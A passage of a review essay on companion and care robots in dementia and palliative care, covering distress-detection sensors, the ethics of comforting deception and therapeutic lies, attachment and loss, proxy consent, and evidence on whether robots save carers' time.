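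These two sorts of objection need different answers. Researchers could test whether a talking robot redirects someone who wants to catch a train, and its maker could improve it if it did badly. No test would satisfy the carer who thinks a machine's company is false, because she objects to the robot being a machine. She might agree that it calms people and still not want it at her relative's bedside.

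The interviews cannot show how common either view is. More than half of the family carers had a graduate or professional degree, all of them had concerns about pain management, and the staff came from a single agency. No patients took part. The interviews do give the reasons of people who know this kind of care well, which are more useful than a count of how many of the 39 volunteers held each view.

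### Detecting distress in people who cannot report it

Monitoring was one of the uses families found acceptable, and a palliative care ward in Freiburg, Germany, has tried a version of it. Researchers fitted beds with radar, movement sensors and a microphone to try to detect pain, breathlessness or anxiety in patients who could no longer express themselves. The beds were not robots, but a robot meant to comfort these patients would also need to detect such symptoms without asking.

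Seibel, Orellana Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of a digital distress detection system in palliative care*, interviewed 20 people from the ward and the research team, who generally thought the idea was useful. Nurses cannot sit with one patient all night, and one nurse described the time away from the bedside as a "black hole" in which someone might be suffering. However, only three patients took part in the pilot. The researchers did not build an algorithm to predict distress, so the staff were judging an alarm that did not yet work.

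The nurses thought that even a working alarm would leave the hardest part to them. One nurse pointed out that dying is itself stressful, so the question is whether this particular distress needs treatment. She said answering it takes hearing, smell, sight, a lot of feeling, and time with the patient. Some experienced nurses expected little benefit for themselves and thought the system would suit beginners, who are also the least able to tell when an alarm is wrong.

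The microphone was recording one night while relatives said goodbye to a dying patient, and a member of the psychosocial team felt that the moment had lost its intimacy. Nurses also objected when the study required staff to move a dying patient into a sensor bed. Some doctors defended the research because it might help future patients, while some nurses put the current patient first. Both groups were concerned for patients' welfare, and a hospice that introduces a robot should expect the same disagreement.

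In *Detecting Distress in Cognitively Impaired People to Prevent Suffering*, Boehlke, Buergi and colleagues (2026) describe a follow-up study in Basel, Switzerland. They plan to monitor 30 patients with ceiling radar, a wearable heart sensor and a microphone. About once an hour, a nurse or doctor will record whether the patient is distressed, and the researchers will look for patterns in the preceding ten minutes of data. The system will delete all other audio, and staff will not make these records while visitors are in the room. The study has no results yet.

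Two features of the study's design limit what a hospice could learn from it. Boehlke and colleagues exclude anyone whom doctors expect to die within 72 hours, because breathing and movement may follow different patterns by then. This is sensible for a small first study, but it leaves out the days when patients are least able to call for help. The researchers also treat the judgement of nurses and doctors as the correct answer, so a system trained this way can learn to detect the pain a good nurse would notice if she were in the room, but not pain she would miss.

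Xu, Smaling and colleagues (2024), in *Noninvasive monitoring technologies to identify discomfort and distressing symptoms*, found 229 papers on other devices that might suit people with limited communication at the end of life. They included any device that could potentially work for someone confined to bed, so inclusion does not mean that a device has been shown to suit this group. According to *Palliative medicine in 2050* (2026), most AI models in palliative care also lack external validation, meaning that nobody has checked them on patients from elsewhere.

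### What changes near death

A robot that works well in a dementia unit could still be unsuitable for a resident there who is dying, because several things change near death. The evidence for some of these changes is much better than for others.

Boehlke and colleagues cite research in which up to 90 per cent of palliative patients had some cognitive impairment before death. Many people become entirely unresponsive in their final days, according to *Perspectives, attitudes and experiences of introducing noninvasive medical technologies in end-of-life care* (2025). Among dying patients who could still communicate, over half were breathless, nearly half were in pain and nearly a third were anxious. It is reasonable to infer that some unresponsive patients suffer in the same way, but nobody can confirm this by asking them.

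The signs that carers rely on, such as a frown, a moan or a change in breathing, can be unreliable. Doctors sometimes sedate dying patients whose suffering they cannot otherwise relieve. Six, Laureys and colleagues (2018) warn in *Comfort in palliative sedation (Compas)* that carers who rely on observation may not detect that a sedated patient is still conscious or in pain. A companion robot has even less information than a carer, and cannot detect whether a patient who lies still is peaceful, sedated or in pain.

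Needs can also change within hours. Clinicians and families know this from experience, but the robot studies contain few measurements of it. Boehlke and colleagues found no published figure for how often patients like theirs become distressed, so they assumed a little over one episode a day. They cite evidence that the share of patients with severe breathlessness rises from 10 to 26 per cent during end-of-life care. A prompting robot might rightly offer a woman a drink at noon, then offer another in the evening, when she can no longer swallow safely. We can infer that someone has to notice the change and alter the robot's settings the same day.

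Patients who can still speak may ask whether they are dying, whether it will hurt or what will happen to a husband left behind. Their relatives may ask too. *Robots in healthcare as envisioned by care professionals* (Soljacic, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 32 professionals, including 12 chaplains, about what robots might do. The participants did not rule robots out of any kind of care, including existential and spiritual care, but they wanted humans to remain the main providers. They were describing what they expected of imagined robots. None of the studies above recorded a dying person asking a real robot such a question, so there are no data on how a robot would answer or how the patient would react.

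No trial is needed to show that a mistake in terminal care may be impossible to make up for later. If a robot upsets a care home resident, staff can apologise, take it away and try to give her a better day tomorrow. A dying patient may not live that long, and then only other patients will benefit if staff find out what went wrong. The same is true of human mistakes, such as failing to notice that a patient was in pain all night. This is therefore a reason both to take great care with robots at the bedside and to want a distress sensor that works. How often such a sensor would raise false alarms or miss real distress is a separate question.

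Finally, relatives have their own stake in what happens in the room because they will remember the death. Hospice staff told Oh and colleagues that they treat the whole family as the unit of care. Technology could make the memory better or worse. The veteran's family saw him die calmly with a robotic cat on his bed, while the family in Freiburg said goodbye beside a live microphone. Miles and colleagues suggest that witnessing a peaceful death can help relatives in bereavement, but their only evidence that a robot contributes to this is that one family was grateful. The Freiburg account is second-hand, since Seibel and colleagues interviewed the staff and not the relatives.

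## Deception, attachment and consent

The robotic cat seems to have comforted the veteran who died with it on his bed, but nobody recorded whether he thought it was alive. Many care staff would say that his belief hardly matters if he was calmer. Some philosophers argue that comfort based on a mistake is worth little, and that carers wrong the patient by encouraging the mistake.

### Whether comfort based on a mistake is a benefit

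*In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006), by a philosopher and an aged-care consultant, argues against robot companions. It starts by claiming that robots cannot care about anyone. Caring for someone sometimes means crying with her, and tears only make sense from a creature that can itself suffer and die. Anyone who feels that a robot cares for her must therefore be mistaken, although the mistake may be an unconscious reaction rather than a belief she would state.

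Sparrow and Sparrow add that people want to be loved, not just to believe they are. They borrow the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that offers a convincing illusion of a much better life. Most of us would refuse it, they argue, because we care about how our lives really are. On this view, a robot that makes a lonely woman happy by misleading her leaves her no better off, and anyone who gives it to her for that purpose manipulates her, even if they do it for her happiness. Robert Sparrow had already argued in *The march of the robot dogs* (2002) that making robotic pets is unethical to the extent that it presupposes or encourages such delusions, so he blames makers as well as carers.

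The argument depends on the comfort coming from the mistake. Sparrow and Sparrow accept that someone might enjoy a robot while knowing exactly what it is, but they compare this to enjoying an interesting view from a window and expect little lasting benefit. They were partly right about PARO, the robotic seal, since much of the pleasure it gave wore off during the Australian trial. But the disabled seal calmed residents about as well as the working one. Residents may simply have liked holding something soft, which doesn't require believing that it loves them. Some may still have taken the disabled seal for a live animal, so the trial cannot settle whether the comfort came from a mistake.

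Some people seem to play along knowingly, much as a theatre audience does. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) describes people with mild dementia who chose to treat PARO as a real seal while aware that it was a robot. Another person told PARO "I love you" and also pointed out where its batteries were. But this does not answer the concern about deception for people who can no longer treat PARO as a seal and remember that it is a robot, and care homes give robots to many such people.

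For them, the better reply is that felt relief counts. A woman who is frightened every evening gains something real if a robotic cat stops the fear, whatever she believes about the cat. Sparrow and Sparrow's argument works better for friendship, where the other's feelings are part of what we want, than for fear, since hardly anyone would want to stay frightened until a true belief could calm them. Sparrow and Sparrow also claim that we have a duty to see the world as it is. That duty can hardly bind someone whose illness makes this impossible, though it might still bind the people around her.

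Defenders of the robots also point out that carers already use make-believe. *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023) compares robotic pets with doll therapy, in which some people with dementia look after a doll as if it were a baby. Carers also tell therapeutic lies, which are falsehoods meant to spare a person with dementia distress. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) lists other reasons for these lies, such as getting someone to take medicine, avoiding aggression or cutting explanations short. It would be inconsistent to accept all these practices and object only to the robots. But carers' use of them does not make them right, and Cox and colleagues note that some may result from a lack of resources.

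Koh and colleagues analysed interviews with 22 care professionals and managers from eight Irish nursing homes. Most supported going along with residents who treated a robotic pet as real, and several thought a realistic appearance helped. A few worried that a resident would become upset because her cat never ate or drank. Koh and colleagues concluded that philosophers have overemphasised deception.

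The interviews are weak evidence for that conclusion. Only seven of the 22 participants had used a robotic pet with residents, and no residents took part. The interviewers originally set out to study what helps or hinders the use of these robots, so some of the participants may have had moral doubts that nobody asked about. Staff also have an interest in the answer, because calmer residents make their work easier.

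Sparrow and Sparrow are right that a robot cannot give someone the love or friendship she wants, but wrong to infer that it cannot benefit her. A care home can reasonably offer a resident a robotic cat to soothe her, but it cannot reasonably claim that the cat meets her need for people. She would still have that need even if the cat did not replace any human contact.

### What a patient can be wrong about

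A patient can be wrong about what the robot is, what it feels, or who is listening through it, and these mistakes have different consequences.

Mistaking a robotic cat for a live one may be harmless, but it can also lead someone to act on the belief. One Irish carer told Koh and colleagues about a resident who risked falling because she kept getting up to fetch milk for her cat, although she could not safely walk to the kitchen alone. She became irritated when staff stopped her.

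Someone can also know that a robot is a machine and still believe that it is fond of her. Designers and carers both encourage this. Designers had a robot called Ryan say that it was feeling hungry, and a member of staff told a hospital patient that PARO seemed to like him. Explaining that PARO is a robot would not necessarily correct that impression. Generated speech is likely to make the problem worse, because a robot with a language model can remember the name of a resident's daughter and tell the resident that it missed her.

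Patients may not see the person operating a robot. Telenoid, a humanoid with a simplified body, carries the voice of a human operator in another place. In one study that Wang and colleagues reviewed, staff explained this to participants beforehand and again just before the session. In another, the operators often used a voice changer to sound more like a child. A robot may also record its user. The Irish staff had little concern about privacy because robotic pets store no personal data, but this reasoning does not apply to a talking robot that sends speech to its maker's servers.

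Kropf (2025), in *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, argues that much of the worry about surveillance is prejudice. He says that a nurse who walks down the corridor with a resident also observes her, and that a robot programmed to protect privacy has no will of its own to break that rule. But the resident can see the nurse and may not know about a robot's microphone, and a recording can last for years. Even if the robot has no will, its maker can share the recording or a thief can copy it. The relief a resident feels does not excuse hiding the microphone, because she gains no comfort from not knowing about it.

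A talking robot can also say false things about the world. The experiment *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) used three scenarios, which PsyPost's *Robots that lie* describes. In one, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband will be home soon. In the other two, a housekeeping robot films a visitor without her knowledge, and a shop robot falsely complains of pain.

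### Which features mislead people

Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies, covering 21 robots and 558 people with dementia, to find out which design features might mislead these users. They sorted the features into four groups. Some imitate signs of life, such as breathing, a heartbeat or blinking. Others suggest a social intention, as when a robotic cat rolls onto its back to invite stroking. Others copy a familiar being, with a seal's flippers or a baby's cry. A few, such as hard plastic and mechanical movement, reveal that the robot is a machine.

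The evidence was too weak to show which of these features cause false beliefs. Most of the robots combine several, and Wang and colleagues call for experiments that vary the features and check what people believe. Movement seems to matter. In one study, most residents understood that a robotic cat or dog was not a real animal, but carers said the residents often changed their minds when it moved. In another study, a participant saw a robotic cat as a machine on some days and as a real cat on others.

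Wang and colleagues give no figure for how many of the 558 people were misled, partly because the usual signs are ambiguous. People without dementia also name robots, talk to them and feel sorry for them. One resident said that a robotic cat had two broken legs and that it was a good job it was not real. A woman with severe dementia repeatedly tried to undress a crying baby robot, and a member of staff thought she was checking its nappy. She probably took it for a baby, but that is someone else's interpretation of her behaviour. Most of the studies relied on researchers and carers to report what people with dementia thought.

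What residents believe also depends on what others tell them, and the studies recorded this poorly. Only seven of the 26 described how anyone introduced the robot. In four, staff or researchers made clear that it was a robot. In two they did not consistently say what it was, and in one they treated it as a human baby. Thirteen studies reported what facilitators said about the robot during sessions. In five, the facilitators encouraged the idea that it was alive. None of the 26 mentioned a debriefing, although some researchers may have held one without reporting it. Residents who seem to have been misled by the robot's fur or voice may therefore have been misled by what the people presenting it said.

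Wang and colleagues define deception as a quick, intuitive impression that the person does not correct by slower reasoning. They object to it because the person has not knowingly chosen to pretend. They would still allow the robot if its therapeutic benefits greatly exceeded the ethical risks, but they leave open who should decide. They advise introducing the robot with simple facts, such as that it has sensors in its whiskers, and going along with a resident's mistake without prompting new ones. They also suggest that designers keep some machine-like features. This is sensible, but the review has no evidence that such features prevent mistakes, and they could make the robot less comforting.

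### When a resident asks for her dead husband

Suppose a widow with dementia asks a talking robot when her husband will come. The robot could correct her, evade the question, distract her or lie.

If the robot corrects the widow, it tells her that her husband has died. Carers are generally advised to keep people in early dementia in touch with the facts, and at that stage she may want the truth and be able to live with it. Later, as Cox and colleagues warn, the same approach can cause distress. She may hear of his death as if for the first time, and then again the next day. A robot cannot give her much comfort by holding her hand, or reliably tell when to stop. If correction is right for her, the robot should call a person to do it. While she has capacity, she can authorise correction by telling her family or carers that she would always rather know.

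If a resident asks when a man who has died is coming, "I don't know when he is coming" is an evasive reply. It is honest if nobody has told the robot's operators that he died, but if his death is in the robot's records, it misleads her by implying that he might come. "I can't answer that, but I'll ask Maria to come" is true in either case, provided that Maria does come. The care provider can approve such a reply for every resident, as long as it makes sure that someone responds to the robot's calls.

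When a woman asks about her husband, a distracting reply might be to ask what he was like, or to offer to play a song they used to dance to. Hospice staff told Oh and colleagues that they steer conversations in a similar way. Wang and colleagues cite Dresser's ranking of deception, which puts distraction and redirection at the mild end and outright lies at the other, as a last resort to protect someone from harm. But distraction can also be used to control people. Researchers in Norwegian nursing homes counted it as informal restraint when staff showed residents photographs to divert their attention while washing them. Asking the woman about her husband is better than changing the subject, since she may be asking because she misses him.

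The robot has an advantage here. One participant in a study that Kropf cites observed that it can answer the same question a hundred times without becoming impatient. The carers who know the widow best could choose suitable topics with her relatives and write them into her care plan. If she keeps asking, the distraction has failed and the robot should call someone.

Finally, the robot could lie and tell the widow that her husband will be home after supper. This may calm her at once, and she may soon forget it. But she may also wait by the door, refuse to go to bed, or hear something different from a nurse. Cox and colleagues point out that a therapeutic lie can lose its effect with use, so the robot would have to keep inventing new ones. Wang and colleagues mention a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping. Presumably he did come back, but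 the widow's comfort would depend on a return that will never happen.

Neither a robot nor its maker should decide whether to lie to a person with dementia. A human carer can watch the person's face, change her approach and explain herself to the family afterwards. A robot would first have to judge whether the person's dementia was advanced enough to justify the lie, and Cox and colleagues doubt that there is a clear way to design one to do so. If a maker built the lie in as a default, it would be deceiving people it had never met. A robot with generated speech might tell the lie without anyone having decided on it.

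The best case for authorising a lie would need the widow's earlier agreement or good evidence of what she would have wanted, a record that gentler replies had failed, a named member of the care team who approved the wording, and a review date. Legal requirements are a separate question. Even then, a carer who knew her could tell the lie instead, and it is hard to see what she would gain from hearing it from a robot.

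### Attachment and loss

Companion robots work partly through attachment, since people are more likely to take comfort in something they care about. Koh and colleagues note that carers tend to welcome attachment in doll therapy because it can meet a need for safety or relieve stress. The Irish staff took a similar view of robotic pets and saw attachment as a problem only when it harmed the resident's well-being.

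Attachment to a robot sometimes caused problems. One resident became so possessive of a robotic pet that she would not let anyone else hold it, so the home tried to buy more. In some homes, attachment disrupted residents' daily routines, and staff discussed the problem and gradually stopped using the robot with them. Wang and colleagues report that some people became distressed when a robotic cat meowed, because they thought it wanted something and could not work out what. In another study, a person with dementia screamed and went looking for a robotic dog that staff had taken away to clean it and change its battery.

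These individual reports cannot show how common such distress is, but they fit the earlier reports of anger when an assistant collected PARO and of depressive symptoms after it had gone. The distress is real even if the relationship was one-sided, so critics who consider the resident's affection a delusion should worry about the loss as much as people who approve of that affection.

The technology partly determines how permanent a loss is. A battery-powered robotic cat will keep purring if its maker closes down, but a talking robot that depends on the company's servers may suddenly stop working, or an update may change its voice and manner.

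Someone with dementia may not understand a shutdown as a technical fault. Wang and colleagues report that when a robotic dog did not respond, residents called it "dead, poor old sod", and that they thought another robot, which had been switched off, might be sick. A resident whose talking companion falls silent could plausibly think it has died or no longer wants to speak to her. Staff might then be tempted to say it has gone on holiday, which would be another therapeutic lie.

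A care provider can reduce these risks before buying a robot by asking the maker which functions work without a server and how much notice customers will get before support ends. Staff can charge the robot while the resident is asleep, keep a spare of the same model, and introduce other comforts before they withdraw it. The hardest case is a dying patient who has come to depend on the robot, because staff may have no time to make that change gradually.

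### Consent when capacity fades

Having a robotic seal on her lap, having her voice recorded and being lied to about her husband are separate matters for a resident, and consent to one does not cover the others. A daughter who signs one form for "a companion robot" may not realise that she is being asked about all three. The resident may still have the capacity to decide some of them herself.

A person's earlier wishes are one guide when she can no longer give informed consent. Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, suggests that advance directives could help. A directive could state whether she would accept a robotic pet, recordings, or a comforting falsehood. But people find it hard to foresee what they will enjoy when they are much more ill. Deusdad reports that older people without care needs tend to reject companion robots,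 partly because they find them inauthentic and fear losing control. Some of these people might later enjoy a robotic cat.

Sparrow and Sparrow proposed putting the use of robots in aged care to a vote by a representative sample of older people, who would first study the evidence and question both roboticists and critics. The organisers would have to offer real alternatives, such as shorter visits from a human carer, because almost anyone might choose a robot over no care at all. Sparrow and Sparrow expected the group to reject most uses of robots in aged care. Such a vote would be a good basis for decisions about public spending, but it could not show what an individual resident with advanced dementia wants at a particular moment.

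If a woman once said she would hate to be given a toy but now smiles whenever she sees the robotic cat, her present pleasure should usually count for more than her earlier wish. The cat is easy to take away, and refusing it would deprive her of comfort to spare her an embarrassment she no longer feels. Her earlier wishes about being recorded or lied to should carry much more weight, because she cannot now judge what either would mean for her.

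Relatives can often help to interpret those wishes. Relational autonomy, which Vallès-Peris and colleagues used to explain their patients' experience with the meal robot, also supports involving other people in decisions. Kropf argues that relatives and friends can identify what the person would want, act on it, and take responsibility for justifying the decision to others. They have to draw on the person's values and, to some extent, set aside their own interests. This standard is stricter than requiring a relative's signature, since a son who wants the robot because it makes his visits easier has not yet given a reason based on the person's values.

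Kropf thinks that robots can support the first two of these tasks in early dementia, for instance by asking what someone wants and telling a nurse. He doubts that a robot can fully justify a decision, but finds it plausible that a stated reason could be useful however the software produced it. For example, a nurse may find it helpful to hear that the robot took Ms X for a walk because she asked. But knowing what triggered the walk does not show that it was a good idea, and a person would still have to answer for it.

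The idea of relational autonomy can also be applied too broadly. Kropf accepts that someone acts autonomously when she freely decides to stay in her chair, but also argues that a robot that intervenes to prevent a fall can strengthen her relational autonomy. Her safety may well justify the intervention, but it would be clearer to say that the robot justifiably overrode her wish. Otherwise, staff could describe almost any well-meant interference as respect for her autonomy.

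Even valid proxy consent cannot replace the resident's own continuing assent, her willingness to go along with the robot each time. Kropf suggests that people who forget their last meeting with a robot can find it new and enjoyable again. The Australian trial gives some reason to doubt this, because its residents had severe cognitive impairment and their pleasure still faded. Kropf also recognises that someone who forgets earlier meetings and finds the robot frightening may have to overcome the same fear at every visit. Staff should therefore introduce the robot afresh each time and ask for the resident's agreement, even if she said yes the day before.

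When a resident cannot answer in words, carers have to judge consent from her behaviour. Deusdad notes that researchers currently do the same, and that most studies take acceptance of the robot for granted. Reaching for the seal or stroking it suggests assent. Pushing it away, turning her head, stiffening or trying to leave should count as refusal, and staff should remove the robot without trying to persuade her. Indifference is harder to interpret. Deusdad points out that some patients see no purpose in a robot, which casts doubt on their acceptance but is not a clear rejection. A carer could leave the seal within reach for a few minutes and take it away if nothing happens.

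A resident who grips her robotic cat when staff come to collect it is expressing a preference. Staff may have to clean the cat or give someone else a turn, but they should treat her resistance as a reason to wait, explain or find a second cat.

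## Whether robots free carers' time or replace human contact

A resident who accepts a robotic cat may see less of her carers as a result, though she never agreed to that. People who promote care robots expect them to take over routine work, such as fetching water and repeating reminders, so that carers can spend the time saved with residents. Critics expect care providers to employ fewer carers instead.

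Both predictions start from a shortage of care workers. *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the world will need 13.5 million more care workers by 2040, an increase of 60 per cent, to keep the present ratio of carers to older people. If posts stay empty, a robot may be company for someone who would otherwise have none. But a care provider that cannot fill its posts, or cannot afford to, has a reason to count a robot as a substitute for staff.

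Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) suspected that robots would "inevitably be used to replace human staff", whatever their designers intended. Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) wrote that robots cannot adequately replace human love and attention, but feared that people would use them for this anyway. Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021), in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, quote both passages as typical of the worry about replacement.

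"Inevitably" is too strong, since a care provider can decide not to replace human contact with robots. But the pessimistic prediction could come true even if the robots work badly. A home could cut an activities post because it owns a robotic seal, and then leave the seal unused. The optimistic prediction comes true only if the robot saves time and the manager lets staff spend that time with residents.

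### The double-benefit argument

Ethicists usually discuss the optimistic prediction as the "double-benefit argument", which *Increasing efficiency and well-being* sets out in three steps. First, ageing societies will soon have too few carers and too little money to meet everyone's needs. Second, socially assistive devices can meet some of those needs with fewer resources, for instance by relieving carers of repetitive tasks. Third, using these devices does not reduce users' well-being or autonomy, and may improve them. The second and third steps are factual claims, so the reviewers checked them against studies that compared a device with an alternative or compared the same people before and after they used a device.

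The reviewers searched for literature up to May 2021, screened more than 9,000 records and kept 39 articles with 1,791 participants. The median study had 25 participants. Most articles measured effects on users, such as mood, agitation, loneliness, engagement and blood pressure. The reviewers found reasonable support for the claim about well-being, at least for PARO and for some groups of people.

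They found almost no evidence for the claim about efficiency. No study showed that a device had relieved carers of tasks, or that carers had used any time saved for other care. Two studies examined costs. One was Mervin and colleagues' costing of the Australian PARO trial. In the other, a robot called iRobi helped people with lung disease keep to their treatment at home after a hospital stay, and produced a net saving. That saving is encouraging, but it came from reminding people about their treatment, not from keeping people with dementia company.

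The reviewers overstate one result against the robots. They call PARO "far less cost-effective" than the same seal with its robotic features turned off, but Mervin and colleagues found that reducing agitation by one point cost almost the same with either. The lack of evidence for time savings is also partly due to how the reviewers searched. They looked for studies of effects on users, so a study that only timed staff would not have qualified, and their data did not cover whether carers felt relieved.

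Trainum and colleagues write that very few studies have found that robots reduce staff workload. Some robots took over small jobs, such as responding to call lights. But in 27 of the 69 studies in their earlier review of care-home robots, staff had to help operate the robot.

The two benefits may also be hard to achieve at the same time, because PARO tended to do better in groups or when someone guided the session, and a carer guiding a session is not free for other work. The reviewers suggest that carers will end up mediating and supervising the devices, much as the Canadian staff expected. Ten of the 39 articles nevertheless refer to the whole double-benefit argument.

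### The work that robots created

The anthropologist James Wright saw this happen in a publicly funded Japanese care home that he calls Sakura. It had 37 care staff, about half of them temporary or part-time, and 80 residents with an average age of 89, almost all of whom had some dementia or a serious physical disability. Wright spent seven months there, watching how staff worked before the home tried any robots, during six-week trials of PARO, the humanoid Pepper and a lifting robot called Hug, and after the robots had gone.

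In AAGE's *Relatives and Robots*, an interview with a fellow anthropologist, Wright concludes that robots in a care home displaced human labour without replacing it. The robots gave carers more to do, because someone had to clean, store, update and move them. Wright says this work tended to push out the skilled part of the job, which was talking with residents and building relationships with them. Staff often spoke of the need to be physically close to residents, but he found that the robots increased the distance. The home's costs also rose.

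The staff rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than either of the other robots, even though it would do the lifting and more than 80 per cent of staff reported back pain. They wanted to care for residents with their own hands, and one said that Hug moved people "like a piece of luggage".

In the 15 studies that Trainum and colleagues reviewed, nursing staff wanted robots to help with heavy work and were divided about social tasks. The carers at Sakura reacted differently to Hug than these findings would suggest. But the staff in the studies were commenting on robots still at the planning stage, and most of the studies included fewer than ten nursing staff. The carers at Sakura might have given the same answer before Hug arrived, because people can sincerely want help with lifting and then dislike its effect on the resident.

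The carers were open to other technology. They kept their records on iPads, and the home later adopted robotic vacuum cleaners because nobody wanted to clean the floors. Using a robot to vacuum doesn't reduce carers' contact with residents, but using one to lift residents does.

After the trials, the home's director decided that none of the three robots had saved enough work, according to Anne Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*, Wright's 2023 book about the project. Allison also notes that the objections came from the staff. Some residents did not mind the robots or even welcomed them, especially PARO. Another review of the book, *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (2024), uses Wright's portrayal of the residents to argue that PARO may have done better than he and the staff thought.

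This is a fair objection to the home's verdict on PARO. Carers judge a robot partly by how it affects their working day and whether it fits their idea of good care, and a resident who enjoys stroking the seal may not share those concerns. But the objection does not show that PARO saves time, because someone still has to bring her the seal and collect it.

The Sakura trial covered one home and lasted only six weeks. Staff are slow with any new equipment at first, so the extra work might have shrunk with practice. But Wright also interviewed managers and staff at several Japanese homes that had bought robots, and found substantial evidence that people had largely stopped using them within a few months. He cites a similar case in Denmark, where care staff stopped using the remotely operated Telenoid because it took extra time. Allison reports that in 2019 only about 10 per cent of more than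 9,000 Japanese eldercare facilities had introduced any kind of care robot.

Some of the problems were faults in particular products. Sakura's manager had hoped that Pepper would sing local songs, but nobody could choose the songs on the trial model. Songs are easy to choose on newer robots. Even with better software, though, someone still has to wipe down a robotic seal's fur and carry the robot from room to room.

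Some evidence also contradicts the prediction of staff cuts. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021) describes Japanese studies that link service robots to some extra jobs and to fewer problems with turnover among long-term care workers. If robots help a home keep its staff, residents benefit from seeing the same carers. But the link could partly reflect which homes buy robots, since a home that can afford them may also be a better employer. The extra workers may also spend their added hours on the equipment rather than with residents.

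### Recent projects in Singapore

On 30 January 2026, the eldercare agency PCF Sparkle Care and the Singapore University of Social Sciences launched a study of about 70 older people at four care centres, according to The Straits Times' *Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore*. It was due to run for about six months. The study uses two robots, Kebbi (around 2,000 Singapore dollars) and Lovot (around 14,000). Lovot is knee-high, moves on wheels, makes baby-like noises and invites hugs.

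The researchers want to know whether the robots make people, especially quiet ones, more open to others during group games and conversations. This hope differs from the two predictions because the robot would help people connect with each other. The agency's chief operating officer said that in an informal trial in 2025, people who had not talked at all began talking or singing to the robots after a week. This does not show whether they also became more open to other people, which the study could find out. An 80-year-old woman with dementia told the newspaper that she still preferred the other people at the centre, although she liked Lovot's patience and thought it would keep her confidences.

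The agency has no plans to cut staff as a result of the study, and it says that robots will not replace employees in supervision or decision-making. But contact also depends on how many people each carer looks after. On the day of the launch, one of the four centres opened a new wing that nearly doubled its capacity, to 85 people at once. Unless the number of staff there grew in proportion, each person would get less attention even if no carer lost a job.

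The six months should have ended around August 2026, but no results seem to have appeared yet. The results will be most useful for this question if the researchers also measure how much time staff and older people spend together.

Temasek Foundation's *First-of-its-kind Singapore study shows AI social robots improve well-being across generations* reports results from another Singapore study, which the charity AWWA ran with the same university. The study gave Lovot to 105 older people and 66 children with high support needs for 12 weeks. Professionals and family carers reported that they had to prompt and supervise people less often and that caring had become easier.

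This is the most direct recent claim that a companion robot frees time, but the evidence is weak. The announcement gives no hours, mentions no comparison group, and combines the results for carers of older people and carers of children. The foundation also helped pay for the study. A carer's sense of relief matters in itself, but it doesn't show that the robot saved time. Staff at Sakura might also have felt relieved during a singing session, even though they had to put Pepper away afterwards.

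Care providers elsewhere in Singapore make similar claims without a study to support them. Lions Home, which has 384 beds in two nursing homes, owns 14 Kebbi robots that sing karaoke with residents. In Lianhe Zaobao's *狮子之家推出陪唱卡拉OK机器人 多种科技助力乐龄生活* (2026), its chairman said the robots will supplement the staff, who can use the time saved to get to know residents as friends. He also said the languages the robots speak are useful, because many of the staff come from Myanmar, India and the Philippines and may not share a language with residents.

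Wright had foreseen this use in Japan. He argued that robots could make it easier to employ migrant carers by covering gaps in language and culture, while making care work less secure and less valued. Residents could also have less conversation with their carers, even if the home employs as many of them as before. If a robot does the talking, a carer can wash and dress someone for months without either of them learning a few words of the other's language. But if the robot translates for them, it could bring them closer.

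### What goes with a delegated task

Care ethics, an approach in moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another, offers an explanation of why handing over a task can also remove contact. The political theorist Joan Tronto divides caring into four phases: attentiveness (noticing that someone needs something), responsibility (taking on that need), competence (meeting it well) and responsiveness (seeing how the person reacts to the care and adjusting).

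One person often does all of this within a minute or two. A carer brings a resident a drink, notices that she is more confused than yesterday, decides to do something about it, and watches whether she swallows safely. A robot can deliver the drink, but the rest may not happen unless someone arranges it separately. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* (Kimani, 2026) gives a similar example of a system that dispenses the right drug at the right dose but cannot judge whether the patient is well enough to take it then.

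Kimani also describes a robot that detects distress in a patient with dementia and soothes her with sounds and movements. When she calms down, staff take this as proof of good care. Kimani objects that the calm hides a loss, because an algorithm has replaced a person who might have asked what was wrong. This is a good reason not to judge a robot by agitation scores alone, since they can improve while the cause of the distress, such as a painful hip, goes unexamined.

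But what the example shows depends on what would have happened without the robot. It deprived her of a visit if a carer would have come and sat with her, but spared her an hour of crying if nobody was free. Kimani acknowledges that homes often turn to robots because they are short of staff, and mentions that South Korea has given Hyodol companion dolls to isolated older people for this reason. The risk is that robots make the shortage easier to tolerate, because a manager has one less reason to fill a vacancy once a resident is quiet.

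The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe has tried to make care ethics useful to engineers. As Kimani explains, her care-centred design applies Tronto's phases to robots and treats them as rearranging caring relationships. Someone must still make sure that the patient's needs are judged accurately and that she gets the right kind of care. The designer of a drink-carrying robot would therefore ask what else a carer does when she brings a drink, and who will do it once the robot has taken over.

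According to Allison, the engineers behind Japan's national project to develop care robots used statistics on daily activities to break care down into categories of need, and did not consult care workers. Wright calls the result "algorithmic care", in which looking after someone becomes a series of separate steps such as feeding, cleaning and moving a body. Asking the carers at Sakura would probably have revealed the objection to Hug before anyone built it.

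Carers may lose skills as well as time. Kimani predicts that those who rely on sensors will slowly lose the ability to notice needs the sensors weren't set up to detect, like a doctor who reads only test results and stops developing clinical judgement. The comparison is plausible, but Kimani offers no measurements of carers' skills, and testing the prediction would mean following the same staff for years. New staff would be most at risk, although the Freiburg nurses thought a distress alarm would suit them. If they learn to answer an alarm before they learn to read a face, they may never be able to tell when the alarm is wrong.

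Robots can take over some tasks with little loss of human contact. Vacuuming involves almost none, while feeding, lifting or comforting someone can involve a great deal, although a rushed carer may provide very little. Before buying a machine for a task, a care home can watch its carers do it to see how much contact they have with residents.

### Whether some patients would prefer a machine

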